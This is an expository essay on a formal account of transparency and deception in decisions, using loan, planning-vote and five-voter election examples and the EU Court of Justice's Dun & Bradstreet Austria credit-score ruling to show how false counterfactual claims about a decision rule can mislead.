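# Defining transparency and deception by what is said about a decision and what would have been decided otherwise

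## Decisions, rules and the standards used to judge them

In ordinary speech, a decision is transparent when the people it affects can find out how it was made, and an account of it is deceptive when it leaves them with a false idea of it. For example, a woman who is refused a loan has her application and the bank's letter, so she knows what she submitted and what the bank decided, but not what it would have decided if she had earned more, asked for half the sum, or lived in another postcode. Her papers would look the same whether the bank had followed a careful scoring formula or had stopped lending that month and refused everybody.

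Many people would judge the fairness of the refusal by that missing information. The omission also lets the bank mislead her without misstating anything in her file. If the letter gives low income as the reason, she will assume that a higher income would have got her the loan. That assumption is false if the bank had stopped lending altogether.

Ben Abramowitz and Nicholas Mattei built formal definitions on this gap in a preprint of September 2025, which they revised and retitled in February 2026. Both work in computational social choice, which uses the methods of computer science to study collective decisions, especially elections. They tie transparency and deception to "the availability and accuracy of statements of facts and counterfactuals". A counterfactual is a statement about what the outcome would have been in a case that did not occur. Roughly, a decision is transparent to a person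 who has enough information to check it against her own standard, and a statement is deceptive if it implies a decision other than the real one. In the first version, the two definitions appear in a short passage late in a general theory of normative standards. The revision changes the definition of deception.

The work seems to have remained a preprint. Abramowitz's list of published papers did not include it as of 2 June 2026, and nobody appears to have published a reply. The definitions have therefore not yet had much public criticism, so it makes sense to examine carefully the particular ideas of a decision and a standard that they rest on.

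### What a decision consists of

The model has four basic terms. A *profile*, written x, is the input to the decision, such as a set of ballots, a loan application, or a prompt to a language model. An *outcome*, written y, is the result. A *rule*, written f, assigns exactly one outcome to every possible profile. A *decision* is the triple (x, f, y), where f(x) = y.

This model treats the rule f as part of the decision, whereas most people would use "the decision" to mean only the outcome, such as a refusal. A bank that refuses an applicant because of her income therefore makes a different decision from one that refuses her because it refuses everyone, even though the profile and outcome are identical.

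A rule fixes a decision for every possible application, including those that nobody will ever submit. If a form has three yes-or-no questions, there are eight possible applications, each of which can be accepted or refused, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Learning that one application was refused eliminates half of them and leaves 128. Each further decision halves the number again, and it takes all eight to single out one rule. With twenty questions there are more than a million possible applications, and one refusal still eliminates only half of the rules. An applicant who sees only her own file therefore learns very little about f.

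In the model, a rule is just a table of inputs and outputs. Two loan officers who would give the same answer to every possible application use the same rule, even if one works through a formula and the other goes by instinct. Motives and reasoning matter only as far as they would change an outcome. The profile must include everything that affects the decision. If an officer turns people down more readily on Fridays, the profile has to include the day of the week, since otherwise the same x would lead to two different outcomes and f would not be a function. The model does not allow for chance, and Abramowitz and Mattei name this as its main limitation. It would not cover a bank that drew lots, unless the draw is counted as part of the profile.

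The smallest interesting case has two profiles and two outcomes, which gives four rules:

| Rule | Outcome for x1 | Outcome for x2 | Read as a lending rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | y1 | y1 | Approve everyone |
| f2 | y1 | y2 | Approve only people with a steady job |
| f3 | y2 | y1 | Approve only people without a steady job |
| f4 | y2 | y2 | Refuse everyone |

In the lending version, x1 is an application from someone with a steady job, x2 is an application from someone without one, y1 is approval and y2 is refusal. A lender can use any of the four rules on either application, so there are eight possible decisions. A triple such as (x1, f1, y2) is not among them, because f1 gives y1 for x1.

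Suppose an applicant without a steady job is refused a loan. Her profile is x2 and her outcome is y2, and two decisions are consistent with these: (x2, f2, y2) and (x2, f4, y2). "You do not have a steady job" and "the bank refused you" are *factual statements* because they concern her actual profile and outcome. Both are true whichever rule the bank used. "With a steady job you would have got the loan" is a *counterfactual statement*. It is true under f2 and false under f4, and this is the only difference between the two decisions.

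The same holds for any number of profiles. Someone who knows the actual profile and outcome is missing only what f would give for each of the other profiles. A full description of a decision therefore consists of two facts and a list of counterfactuals. This is why Abramowitz and Mattei can define transparency and deception by statements of these two kinds, without a further category for "the bank's real reasons". Whether this leaves out something important depends on what people want from a decision, which the model represents separately.

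### Standards as ways of sorting decisions

The device is the *axiom*. An axiom A gives every decision a value of 1 or 0: the decision obeys or it violates. Put differently, an axiom is a partition of all possible decisions into an acceptable part and an unacceptable part. Any partition will do, including ones that no sane person would defend. With eight decisions there are 2⁸ = 256 partitions, so the small example already has 256 axioms. (That this equals the number of rules for the three-question form is a coincidence.)

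An axiom stands for a person's whole normative position. Someone with several requirements can join them with "and" into a single axiom. An axiom cannot express degree, so a refusal that narrowly misses a person's standard and one that violates everything she cares about both get a 0. Abramowitz and Mattei suggest axioms that rank or score decisions for later work.

The word "axiom" comes from social choice theory, where it normally means a property of a voting rule, such as that no single voter can dictate the result. Schmidtlein and Endriss (2024), in *Voting by Axioms (Extended Abstract)*, had already tied axioms less closely to any one fixed voting rule. For each set of reported preferences, they look for the most appealing set of axioms that would entail a unique decision. Abramowitz and Mattei go further and treat axioms as properties of decisions. "The bank must approve my loan" then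 counts as a standard just as "no voter may dictate" does, although it does not concern how the bank reached its decision.

Axioms differ in which parts of the decision one has to look at:

| Class | What settles whether a decision obeys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Nothing: all decisions obey, or none do | "Whatever the bank does is fine" |
| Structural | The profile | "The application must be complete" |
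| Procedural | The rule | "The bank must use its published formula" |
| Consequentialist | The outcome | "The bank must approve the loan" |
| Blackbox | The profile and the outcome | "People with a steady job must get approval" |
| Caudal | The rule and the outcome | "A refusal must come from a rule that the regulator has licensed; an approval may come from any rule" |
| Exigent | The profile and the rule | "The bank must use one formula for employees and another for the self-employed" |

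A trivial axiom can be negative as well as positive. For example, a person who thinks all lending at interest is wrong will reject all eight decisions. The bank cannot satisfy a structural axiom by deciding differently. If the application is incomplete, the axiom rejects both approval and refusal.

Procedural axioms can cover much more than the name of a formula. "Two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex must get the same answer" is procedural because it restricts the table of inputs and outputs, regardless of which application actually arrived. No single file could show that the bank complies with it. A blackbox axiom is easier to check, because the file is enough and nobody has to look inside the process. Structural and consequentialist axioms need only half of the file.

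"Caudal" means "of the tail", and the rule f and the outcome y are the tail of the triple (x, f, y). If f2 is the only licensed rule, the caudal axiom in the table accepts five of the eight decisions, namely the four approvals and the one refusal that comes from f2. It accepts f3 when it leads to an approval and rejects it when it leads to a refusal, so no list of permitted rules could replace the axiom.

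The wording of a standard can suggest the wrong class. "A refusal is acceptable only if the same rule would have approved somebody" is procedural, although it sounds causal because it mentions an outcome and a rule. In the example, f4 is the only rule that refuses everybody. The standard therefore rejects both decisions made with f4 and accepts the other six, which makes it the procedural axiom "do not use f4".

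An exigent axiom makes the acceptable rule depend on the case at hand. In the small example, "use f1 if the profile is x1 and f4 if it is x2" is exigent. It accepts only (x1, f1, y1) and (x2, f4, y2). Most axioms are exigent by a count of partitions, although this one looks contrived. Of the 256 axioms, 16 depend on at most profile and outcome, 64 depend on at most rule and outcome, and four belong to both groups. Together these groups cover all the simpler classes and contain 76 axioms, so the other 180 are exigent.

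The number of partitions is not evidence about what people want, and most of the 180 correspond to no view that anyone holds. Abramowitz and Mattei note that blackbox and procedural axioms, which are easier to state, cover most of the formal literature. They also think that real preferences over decisions can be caudal or exigent, and the next example shows a fairly ordinary way this can happen.

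### "A Pareto-optimal outcome" and "a Pareto-efficient rule"

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. A rule is Pareto-efficient if it gives a Pareto-optimal outcome for every profile. Requiring the outcome to be Pareto-optimal and requiring the rule to be Pareto-efficient are different standards for decisions, though people use them interchangeably for many purposes.

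The four rules in the earlier table could apply to a town with two residents and one empty plot. Outcome y1 is a park and y2 is a car park. In profile x1 both residents vote for the park, and in x2 both vote for the car park. The example leaves out disagreement because either outcome would then be Pareto-optimal. The Pareto-optimal outcome is y1 for x1 and y2 for x2. Only f2 gives that outcome in both profiles, so it is the only Pareto-efficient rule.

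Suppose both residents want the park and the town builds it, but the town was using f1, under which it would have built a park whatever the ballots contained. The decision is (x1, f1, y1). Its outcome is Pareto-optimal, since both residents got what they wanted, but its rule is not Pareto-efficient, since under x2 the town would have built a park when both residents wanted a car park.

The demand that the outcome be Pareto-optimal is a blackbox axiom. It is not consequentialist, even though it mentions only the outcome, because checking whether a park is Pareto-optimal requires looking at the ballots. The demand that the rule be Pareto-efficient is procedural. A Pareto-efficient rule always yields a Pareto-optimal outcome, but a Pareto-optimal outcome can also come from a rule that ignores everybody's ballots and is right by chance.

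A resident may have reason to hold the stricter standard even though she got the park she wanted. She may expect further decisions from the same rule, or she may mind that her vote made no difference. If this is the only decision the town will ever make, and the residents care only about the plot, it's hard to see a reason for the stricter standard. The two standards give different verdicts on (x1, f1, y1), and the model allows a person to hold either one without ranking them.

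Combining demands of this sort can produce an exigent axiom unintentionally. Say a resident wants a Pareto-optimal outcome and also wants the town to stick to the two rules in its charter, f1 and f2. The first demand is blackbox and the second is procedural. The combinations that satisfy both are (x1, f1, y1), (x1, f2, y1) and (x2, f2, y2). Rule f1 is acceptable when x1 comes up but not when x2 does, so the combined standard is exigent. Abramowitz and Mattei make the same point about people who care about both fairness before the case is known (ex ante) and fairness in the result (ex post).

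### When two standards allow the same pairs

Removing the rule from every decision that obeys an axiom leaves a set of profile-outcome pairs. Two axioms are *extensionally equivalent* if this leaves the same set for both.

"The outcome must be Pareto-optimal" leaves the set {(x1, y1), (x2, y2)}. The demand for a Pareto-efficient rule, which in this example amounts to "use f2", leaves the same set. Here are their verdicts on all eight decisions:

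| Decision | Blackbox axiom: the pair must be (x1, y1) or (x2, y2) | Procedural axiom: use f2 |
|---|---|---|
| (x1, f1, y1) | obeys | violates |
| (x1, f2, y1) | obeys | obeys |
| (x1, f3, y2) | violates | violates |
| (x1, f4, y2) | violates | violates |
| (x2, f1, y1) | violates | violates |
| (x2, f2, y2) | obeys | obeys |
| (x2, f3, y1) | violates | violates |
| (x2, f4, y2) | obeys | violates |

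The axioms differ on (x1, f1, y1) and (x2, f4, y2), which the blackbox axiom accepts and the procedural axiom rejects. In both cases the rule is constant, meaning it gives the same outcome for every profile, and that outcome happens to be on the list.

Other axioms have the same set of pairs. Two decisions lead from x1 to y1, one by f1 and one by f2, and an axiom can accept either or both, which makes three options. The two decisions that lead from x2 to y2, by f2 and by f4, also give three options, so nine axioms are extensionally equivalent. The blackbox axiom is the most permissive of the nine, since it accepts all four decisions. "Use f2" and the exigent axiom "use f1 on x1 and f4 on x2" are also among the nine, even though they have no acceptable decision in common.

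Abramowitz and Mattei prove that the link between outcome standards and rule standards is general. For any blackbox axiom that lists at least one acceptable outcome for every profile, we can collect all the rules that always choose a listed outcome. The requirement to use one of these rules is a procedural axiom, and it is extensionally equivalent to the blackbox axiom. No two such blackbox axioms lead to the same collection of rules. If their lists differ, some pair (x, y) of a profile and an outcome is on one list but not the other. Some rule that follows the first list gives y for x, so that rule cannot be in the collection for the second. If a blackbox axiom leaves some profile without an acceptable outcome, no rule can satisfy it and the collection is empty.

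Extensional equivalence is thus a weak relation between standards, much weaker than agreement about decisions, but it is all that anyone can establish by testing or training a system on inputs and outputs alone. It also explains why two people can read the same refusal letter and only one of them can tell whether it meets their standard. An applicant without a steady job may hold that banks should lend to people with steady jobs and refuse everyone else. If that is all she requires, her own file is enough to show that the refusal meets her standard. Her file is not enough if she requires the bank to have used f2, because a bank that refuses everyone would have sent her the same letter.

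## Transparency as enough information to check a decision

*Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) defines transparency relative to what a person requires of a decision. For a person who holds axiom A, a decision is transparent if she has "sufficient information about the decision" to tell whether it meets A. Whether a refusal letter is enough to check a refusal therefore depends on what its reader requires.

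Under this definition, a decision is transparent only relative to an axiom, the standard that someone requires the decision to meet. Suppose a loan applicant's only axiom is "the bank must approve my loan". A refusal without reasons is fully transparent to her, since she can see that it violates her axiom. A person who would accept anything the bank did has a trivial axiom, so even a secret decision is transparent to her because she has nothing to check.

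The definition also concerns what information a person has, regardless of what anyone has told her. A bank can be transparent without telling her anything if she already knows enough, and sending her forty pages doesn't necessarily make it transparent. A letter that she has no reason to believe, for example, gives her little information about the rule. The definition doesn't specify how much evidence she needs before a statement counts as information. This gap matters because the bank is usually her only source on f.

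### What suffices for each kind of standard

An applicant normally has her own file, meaning the profile and the outcome. The table shows the classes of axiom for which that file is always enough to check the decision, and how two other packages of information compare.

| Class of axiom | Least that always suffices | Profile and outcome (x, y) | Rule and outcome (f, y) | Profile and rule (x, f) |
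|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Structural | x | Yes | No | Yes |
| Procedural | f | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consequentialist | y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackbox | x and y | Yes | No | Yes |
| Caudal | f and y | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exigent | x and f | No | No | Yes |

The last column contains only "yes" because the profile and the rule together determine the outcome in principle, though somebody still has to apply the rule to the profile. Abramowitz and Mattei notice that this step matters for only some exigent axioms. Checking "If Carl is voting, use unanimity; otherwise use majority rule" requires knowing only the rule and whether Carl's ballot is in the profile. They call such an axiom reducible. An author who wants one voting rule for a best-paper prize, unless another rule would give him the prize, has an irreducible axiom, because checking it requires knowing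 who wins.

### The definition as a test

Abramowitz and Mattei's definition can be restated in a form that is easier to apply. A decision is transparent to a person if the decisions compatible with what she knows either all satisfy her axiom or all violate it. She doesn't have to know which of them was actually made.

In the lending example, suppose an applicant has a steady job and the bank approves her loan. She sees (x1, y1). Two decisions are compatible with this, because both f1 (approve everyone) and f2 (approve only people with a steady job) would have approved her.

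| Her standard | (x1, f1, y1) | (x1, f2, y1) | Can she check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use f1" | obeys | violates | No |
| "Use f1 or f2" | obeys | obeys | Yes |
| "Use f3" | violates | violates | Yes |
| "Use f1 on x1 and f4 on x2" | obeys | violates | No |

The approved applicant doesn't know the rule, but she can check two of the first three standards, even though all three are procedural. "Use f1 or f2" amounts to "use a rule that approves people with a steady job", and her own approval shows that the bank did. If the bank refuses an applicant without a steady job, her file leaves f2 and f4 as possible rules, so she cannot check "use f1 or f2". The information associated with an axiom's class is therefore always enough to check the axiom, but a particular case may need less.

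Often a file can expose a violation even when it could never confirm compliance. If the bank refuses someone with a steady job, that one letter proves it did not use f2. The exigent standard in the last row allows only f4 for people without a steady job, and f4 refuses everyone, so an approval for such a person shows that the bank violated the standard. For any class, if no acceptable decision leads to the pair (x, y), that pair alone is enough to show a violation.

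The test also gives a rough measure of how much a disclosure achieves. In the small example, the file (x1, y1) makes the decision transparent for 128 of the 256 axioms. For each of these, either both decisions compatible with the file satisfy the axiom or neither does, and the other six can go either way, which gives 2 × 2⁶ axioms. Knowing only the rule also leaves two possible decisions, one for each profile, so it makes the decision transparent for 128 axioms too, though not the same ones. With longer forms, the rule alone rules out more decisions than a single file does. A form with three yes-or-no questions has 2,048 possible decisions, of which a single file leaves 128 and the rule alone leaves eight.

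If two or more decisions remain on the list, one satisfies some axiom that another violates, and the decision is opaque to anyone who holds that axiom. An institution that wanted to be transparent to everyone, whatever axioms they hold, would have to disclose the whole decision, including the rule's outcome for every profile that did not occur.

### Where the definition comes under strain

Suppose the bank publishes the complete code of its scoring program, and an applicant requires that two applications which differ only in sex get the same decision. The code fixes f, so the code and her file together are compatible with only one decision, and by the test that decision seems transparent to her. But she may be unable to work out whether the code meets her requirement. If the form has sixty yes-or-no questions and one of them gives the applicant's sex, there are 2⁵⁹ pairs of applications to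 compare, which would take a computer about 18,000 years at a million pairs a second. If the program is short, she might simply see that it never reads that answer, but a lay reader could not check a large neural network this way.

"Sufficient information" can mean that the answer follows from the information a person has, or that she can work the answer out in practice. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish transparency in principle from transparency in practice. They hold that the second is what matters for the ethics of AI, since even the designers of a machine-learning system often cannot fully understand it. The practical sense also fits ordinary usage better, since people wouldn't call a bank open with a customer for giving her a puzzle that would take 18,000 years to solve.

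The test can follow the practical reading if the list includes every decision that she cannot rule out with the time and skill she has. But transparency then depends on her abilities as well as her axiom, and the model does not describe abilities. In principle, more true information can only shorten the list, so it can never make a transparent decision opaque. The practical reading loses this convenient feature, because extra pages can keep her from finding the one she needs.

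The definition assumes that the person has a standard, but many people who get a refusal letter have only a vague sense that something may be wrong with the decision. If an applicant is torn between two standards, the definition could require enough information to check both. That doesn't help someone whose standard changes because of what she learns. For example, a woman who has never thought about postcodes may start to object to their use when she reads that the bank uses them. The decision was transparent under her old standard but may be opaque under her new one, even though she has only gained information.

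The definition works better when stakeholders disagree about whether a disclosure is good enough. An applicant with a blackbox axiom may need nothing beyond her file, while a regulator who must enforce equal treatment of the sexes needs the rule. Both can be reasonable because no single amount of disclosure is correct. Andrada and colleagues add that users and regulators may need different information even when both are assessing the same thing, such as whether a system is trustworthy. The test allows for this when the two start from different knowledge. A refused applicant without a steady job cannot tell f2 from f4, but a regulator who has already seen the bank approve somebody under the same rule can eliminate f4 and needs nothing more to check the demand for f2.

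Partial information is a harder problem for the definition. Suppose someone requires one particular rule for the three-question form and sees the files one by one, and each fits that rule. After the seventh file, two rules remain possible. Under the definition, the decision is non-transparent until the person sees the eighth file, and then it is transparent. Andrada and colleagues treat transparency in practice as a matter of degree, and most people would agree that seven files are better than one.

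The model can't properly grade how close a person is to being able to check a decision, because it assigns no probabilities to the different rules. The share of compatible decisions that obey the axiom is a poor substitute. After seven files it is one half, which is far too pessimistic if the bank's answers have followed a sensible pattern so far. The number of axioms served, 128 of 256 in the small example, measures only how many people could check the decision.

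### What other accounts of transparency include

The word has many other uses. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven, from disclosing how a company collects data to disclosing enough detail to reproduce a system's performance. Ideally, they want people to be able to decide for themselves whether an AI system and its decisions are trustworthy, so they call for information that is honest, that its audience can understand, and that helps explain the behaviour users encounter when they use the system.

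This account treats transparency as disclosure to an audience, and it covers clarity and good faith, which Abramowitz and Mattei leave out. Under their definition, at least on the in-principle reading, a bank is transparent even if it grudgingly releases an unreadable document, as long as the document is sufficient. But Mei and colleagues ask for honest information to be as comprehensive as necessary, which raises the question of what it is necessary for. An axiom answers this by requiring enough information for the applicant to reach a verdict. Further disclosure adds nothing to transparency in Abramowitz and Mattei's sense, though it may be useful for something else.

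Another account equates transparency with understanding how a system works. Andrada and colleagues describe this as seeing into the system, and they include its energy use, the labour behind it and its effects on the people who rely on it. The triple (x, f, y) leaves these out unless somebody writes them into the profile or the outcome. It also leaves out the mechanism. A rule is only a table of inputs and outputs, so no axiom can require the bank to use a formula rather than an officer's instinct. Someone who wants to repair the program, or to predict how it will fail after an update, needs to understand the mechanism. But a general understanding of neural networks may not shorten her list of compatible decisions.

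In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the account closest to Abramowitz and Mattei's. They propose that institutions explain an automated decision by describing a change in the input that would have changed the result. Their example is a bank that tells an applicant it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her the loan if she earned £45,000. Ideally, the explanation should describe the smallest sufficient change. It should help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change next time. None of this requires her to understand the program's internal logic, so the bank can keep its trade secrets.

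In the model, such an explanation reveals the rule's outcome for one more profile. With only two profiles, this identifies the whole rule. If the refused applicant without a steady job learns that she would have got the loan with one, she knows that the rule was f2. For the three-question form, the explanation cuts the number of compatible rules from 128 to 64. It can reveal much more if the applicant knows that the bank has found the smallest change. If that change involves two answers, the bank would also have refused her after a change to any single answer. She then knows the outcome for five of the eight possible applications, and only eight rules remain compatible.

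Whether this makes the decision transparent depends again on her axiom. If she requires equal treatment of the sexes, "as a man you would have got the loan" proves a violation, but the sentence about £45,000 does not show whether there was one. The bank chooses which sentence she gets. Such choices are a central complaint in Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency*, which is about governments that use algorithms. Pamuk argues that a person who receives a counterfactual can act on it or ignore it, but must take it on authority because she cannot scrutinise it. Whoever selects it therefore gains some power over what she does next. In Pamuk's example, a child-protection algorithm tells parents what they must change to keep their child, and they would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

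Wachter and colleagues recommend giving the person several different counterfactuals, because a single one may point to something she cannot change, even though a change she could make would also have changed the decision. Having several tells her more about f but gives her no reason to trust any of them. Pamuk's objection therefore still holds unless somebody can check what the bank says.

Counterfactual explanations offer help in getting a different result, which Abramowitz and Mattei's definition leaves out. If a loan applicant requires only that the bank approve her loan, a refusal is fully transparent to her under that definition, even though she doesn't know what to do about it.

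### An Austrian credit score before the EU's Court of Justice

European courts have had to settle some of these questions. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it withheld the rest, citing trade secrecy. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, and a court in Vienna then had to decide what information the company had to give her.

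The Viennese court's expert wanted CK to receive the data that the company had processed, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data counted the same. In the model's terms, these are the profile and the rule. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after her own, so that she could verify this information.

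The Court of Justice, by contrast, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judgment supports the practical reading of "sufficient information". It also supersedes the premise, stated by Wachter and colleagues in 2017, that the regulation contained no legally binding right to explanation.

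The judgment accepts counterfactual information as one way to explain a credit score but doesn't require it. For profiling of this kind, the Court of Justice wrote that the Viennese court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the case, says this "could in particular be appropriate". The judgment doesn't specify which data to vary. That choice matters because telling a person how a different income would have changed her score doesn't help her if she objects to the use of her address.

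The legal test also differs from Abramowitz and Mattei's in its criterion, which is whether the explanation enables a person to express her view and contest the decision, whatever her own standard may be. The company therefore does not have to guess what CK requires of a credit score, but an explanation can satisfy the law and still leave her unable to judge the decision by her own standard.

The Viennese court also asked whether the information must let CK determine if the company had really decided as it described. The Court of Justice considered this question together with two others, and its answer doesn't explicitly give her a way to verify this. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand that material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. A decision can therefore be transparent to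 a judge but not to the person it concerns.

CK had good reason to want to check the decision. The information the company gave her showed very good credit standing, but according to the Viennese court, the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that if this discrepancy is real, the company must explain how it arrived at the actual result.

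## Deception as a false description of a decision

If the discrepancy in CK's case is real, anyone relying on the information from Dun & Bradstreet would have pictured a different decision from the one the company made. Abramowitz and Mattei define deception by this mismatch between the decision a statement implies and the real one. They leave out the speaker's motives, so a clerk who honestly misreads the manual can deceive an applicant as much as a liar can.

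### The definitions of 2025 and 2026

Suppose the real decision is (x, f, y) and a statement implies that it was (x′, f′, y′). In their 2025 version, Abramowitz and Mattei hold that the statement deceives a person with axiom A if A(x, f, y) = 0 and A(x′, f′, y′) = 1. Such a statement makes a decision that violates her axiom look like one that obeys it.

Under the 2026 definition, the statement is deceptive if the decision it implies differs from the real one in any respect. The listener's axiom, A, determines only whether the deception is *material* to her. It is material if A gives the two decisions different values and immaterial if the values are the same.

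In the lending example, the bank can approve everyone (f1), only people with a steady job (f2), only people without one (f3), or nobody (f4). The listener requires f2.

| Real decision | Implied decision | Her verdict on each | 2025 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1, f1, y1) | (x1, f2, y1) | violates, obeys | Deceptive | Deceptive and material |
| (x1, f2, y1) | (x1, f1, y1) | obeys, violates | Not deceptive | Deceptive and material |
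| (x2, f1, y1) | (x2, f3, y1) | violates, violates | Not deceptive | Deceptive but immaterial |
| (x1, f2, y1) | (x2, f2, y2) | obeys, obeys | Not deceptive | Deceptive but immaterial |

If the bank approves everyone but claims to lend only to people with steady jobs, it falsely reassures this listener, and both definitions count that as deception. But a bank that lends only to people with steady jobs might advertise that it approves everyone, to attract customers. She would then think the bank reckless even though it meets her standard. Under the 2025 definition, the advertisement doesn't deceive her, because it makes the bank look worse to her.

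The 2025 definition seems too narrow. A losing candidate who falsely tells his supporters that officials rigged the count makes an acceptable decision look unacceptable, and most people would call this deception. The 2025 definition does isolate the lie that an institution has most reason to tell the people who judge it. But this lie is also easy to identify under the 2026 definition, as a material deception about a decision that violates the listener's axiom.

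The revision also makes deception independent of the audience. In the small example, suppose a false statement implies a decision other than the real one. Of the 256 possible axioms, 128 give the two decisions different values, and 64 of those reject the real decision and accept the implied one. Under the 2025 definition, the statement deceives only people who hold one of those 64 axioms. Under the 2026 definition, it is deceptive whoever hears it, and it is material to people who hold any of the 128.

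The 2026 definition makes many harmless simplifications deceptive. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns over £30,000 unless they have been bankrupt in the past six years. In a letter to a woman who earns £25,000 and has never been bankrupt, it says that it approves everyone who earns over £30,000. The letter correctly implies that she would have been approved if she had earned that much. But it also implies a rule without the exception for bankrupts, so it is deceptive under the definition, though immaterial unless her standard concerns how the bank treats bankrupts. Institutions will routinely write such sentences if they have to explain complex rules concisely, as the Court of Justice requires for credit scores. Calling a statement deceptive in this sense is therefore a weak criticism by itself, and whether the deception is material matters more.

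### When only the rule is false

A statement can misdescribe only the profile or only the rule. If the bank approves everyone, for example, it can misdescribe only the profile by reporting that a successful applicant had no steady job when she had one. To give a consistent account with a false outcome, however, the bank must also give a false profile or a false rule, because the profile and the rule determine the outcome. The statement "You have a steady job, we approve everyone, and we refused you", for instance, describes no possible decision.

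An applicant can usually catch a false profile or a false outcome, because she knows what she submitted and whether she got the money. A journalist who has not seen her file could be wrong about all three parts of the decision.

*Counterfactual deception* reports the profile and the outcome correctly but implies a rule that the decision-maker did not use. Suppose a bank that refuses everyone turns down an applicant without a steady job and tells her that she would have got the loan if she had one. The real decision is (x2, f4, y2) and the implied one is (x2, f2, y2). Both contain her actual profile, x2, and the actual refusal, y2, but the implied rule, f2, is false because the bank would have refused her even with a steady job.

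This is harder to notice because the false rule gives the same outcome for the listener's profile as the real one, so she cannot disprove the bank's account from her own file. The details she can check are true, which may even give her some reason to trust the rest. If she requires f2, the deception is also material, because she will wrongly conclude that the bank met her standard.

To expose the false rule, she needs a case where it gives a different outcome from the real one. With the three-question form, 127 false rules fit her file. Seeing the file of someone who gave different answers would rule out 64 of them and leave 63. A file with the same answers as hers would rule out none. If a false rule differs from the real one for only one of the eight possible applications, she can't rule it out until somebody submits that application and she learns the outcome.

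### An election with five voters

Abramowitz and Mattei use voting rules that often elect the same candidate to illustrate the problem. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats each of the others head to head, and some elections have none. The *Copeland rule* gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win, subtracts one for each defeat, and elects whoever has the most points. The *Borda rule* instead awards points by position on the ballot. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. *Black's rule* elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise.

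In a small election, two voters rank the candidates a-b-c, two rank them b-c-a, and one ranks them c-a-b. The table shows the result and what it would have been if the last voter had submitted a-b-c instead.

| | Actual ballots | Last voter submits a-b-c |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | a wins 3–2 | a wins 3–2 |
| b against c | b wins 4–1 | b wins 5–0 |
| a against c | c wins 3–2 | a wins 3–2 |
| Condorcet winner | None | a |
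| Borda scores | a 5, b 6, c 4 | a 6, b 7, c 2 |
| Borda rule elects | b | b |
| Black's rule elects | b | a |
| Copeland rule elects | Three-way tie | a |

On the actual ballots, each candidate loses one pairwise comparison, so there is no Condorcet winner and Black's rule uses the Borda scores. Candidate b scores 6, with 2 × 1 from the a-b-c voters, 2 × 2 from the b-c-a voters and 0 from the last voter. This is the highest score, so Borda's rule and Black's rule both elect b.

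Suppose the organisers used Black's rule but announce that they used the Borda rule. Anyone can add up the points from the ballots and confirm that b has the highest score. The announcement fits the actual ballots, but it is wrong about the ballots in the right-hand column, where Borda would still have elected b and Black's rule would have elected a.

The mistake matters most obviously to the last voter, who ranked b last. Under Black's rule, she could have got her second choice, a, by submitting a-b-c, but the announcement implies that this ballot would have made no difference. Under the real Borda rule, the best she could have done for a was a tie with b, by submitting a-c-b.

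The organisers would have found it harder to claim they used the Copeland rule, because it gives a three-way tie on the actual ballots and an attentive voter would ask how they had broken the tie. A false claim about the rule must fit the visible facts to go unnoticed. Several rules often fit, so organisers who wanted to please everybody could name a different one to each voter.

Whether the claim about the Borda rule is material depends on what the listener requires:

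| Her standard | Black's rule, which the organisers used | Borda rule, which they claim | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "b must win" | obeys | obeys | No |
| "If these ballots have a Condorcet winner, that candidate must win" | obeys | obeys | No |
| "The rule must be Pareto-efficient" | obeys | obeys | No |
| "The organisers must use the Borda rule" | violates | obeys | Yes |
| "The rule must elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one" | obeys | violates | Yes |

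The standard about "these ballots" is a blackbox axiom, and it is trivially satisfied here because no candidate is a Condorcet winner. The standard in the last row uses almost the same words but is procedural. Someone who holds it has no reason to object to Black's rule, but the announcement wrongly leads her to think she does. The false claim isn't material to everyone who cares about the rule, though. Someone who requires only that the rule be Pareto-efficient still reaches the correct verdict, because both rules are.

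Under the 2025 definition, the announcement deceives only the person who insists on the Borda rule, but under the 2026 definition it is deceptive whoever hears it. In the revised paper, however, Abramowitz and Mattei write that the claim about the Borda rule would not be deceptive to someone with a blackbox axiom. This follows from the 2025 definition, but under the 2026 definition that replaced it, the claim is deceptive but immaterial to her.

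### Vague statements and silence

Both definitions are about statements that imply one particular decision, but most statements about decisions are vaguer. For example, "We lend to people with steady jobs" is true under both f1 and f2. Under the natural extension, a statement implies a set of decisions and is deceptive if the real decision is not in the set.

A statement can then be deceptive even if it conveys hardly any information. Suppose a bank that uses the three-question form has stopped lending, but writes to a refused applicant that different answers would have got her the loan, without saying which. Her file fits 128 rules, and the letter eliminates only the one that refuses everybody, which is the rule the bank used.

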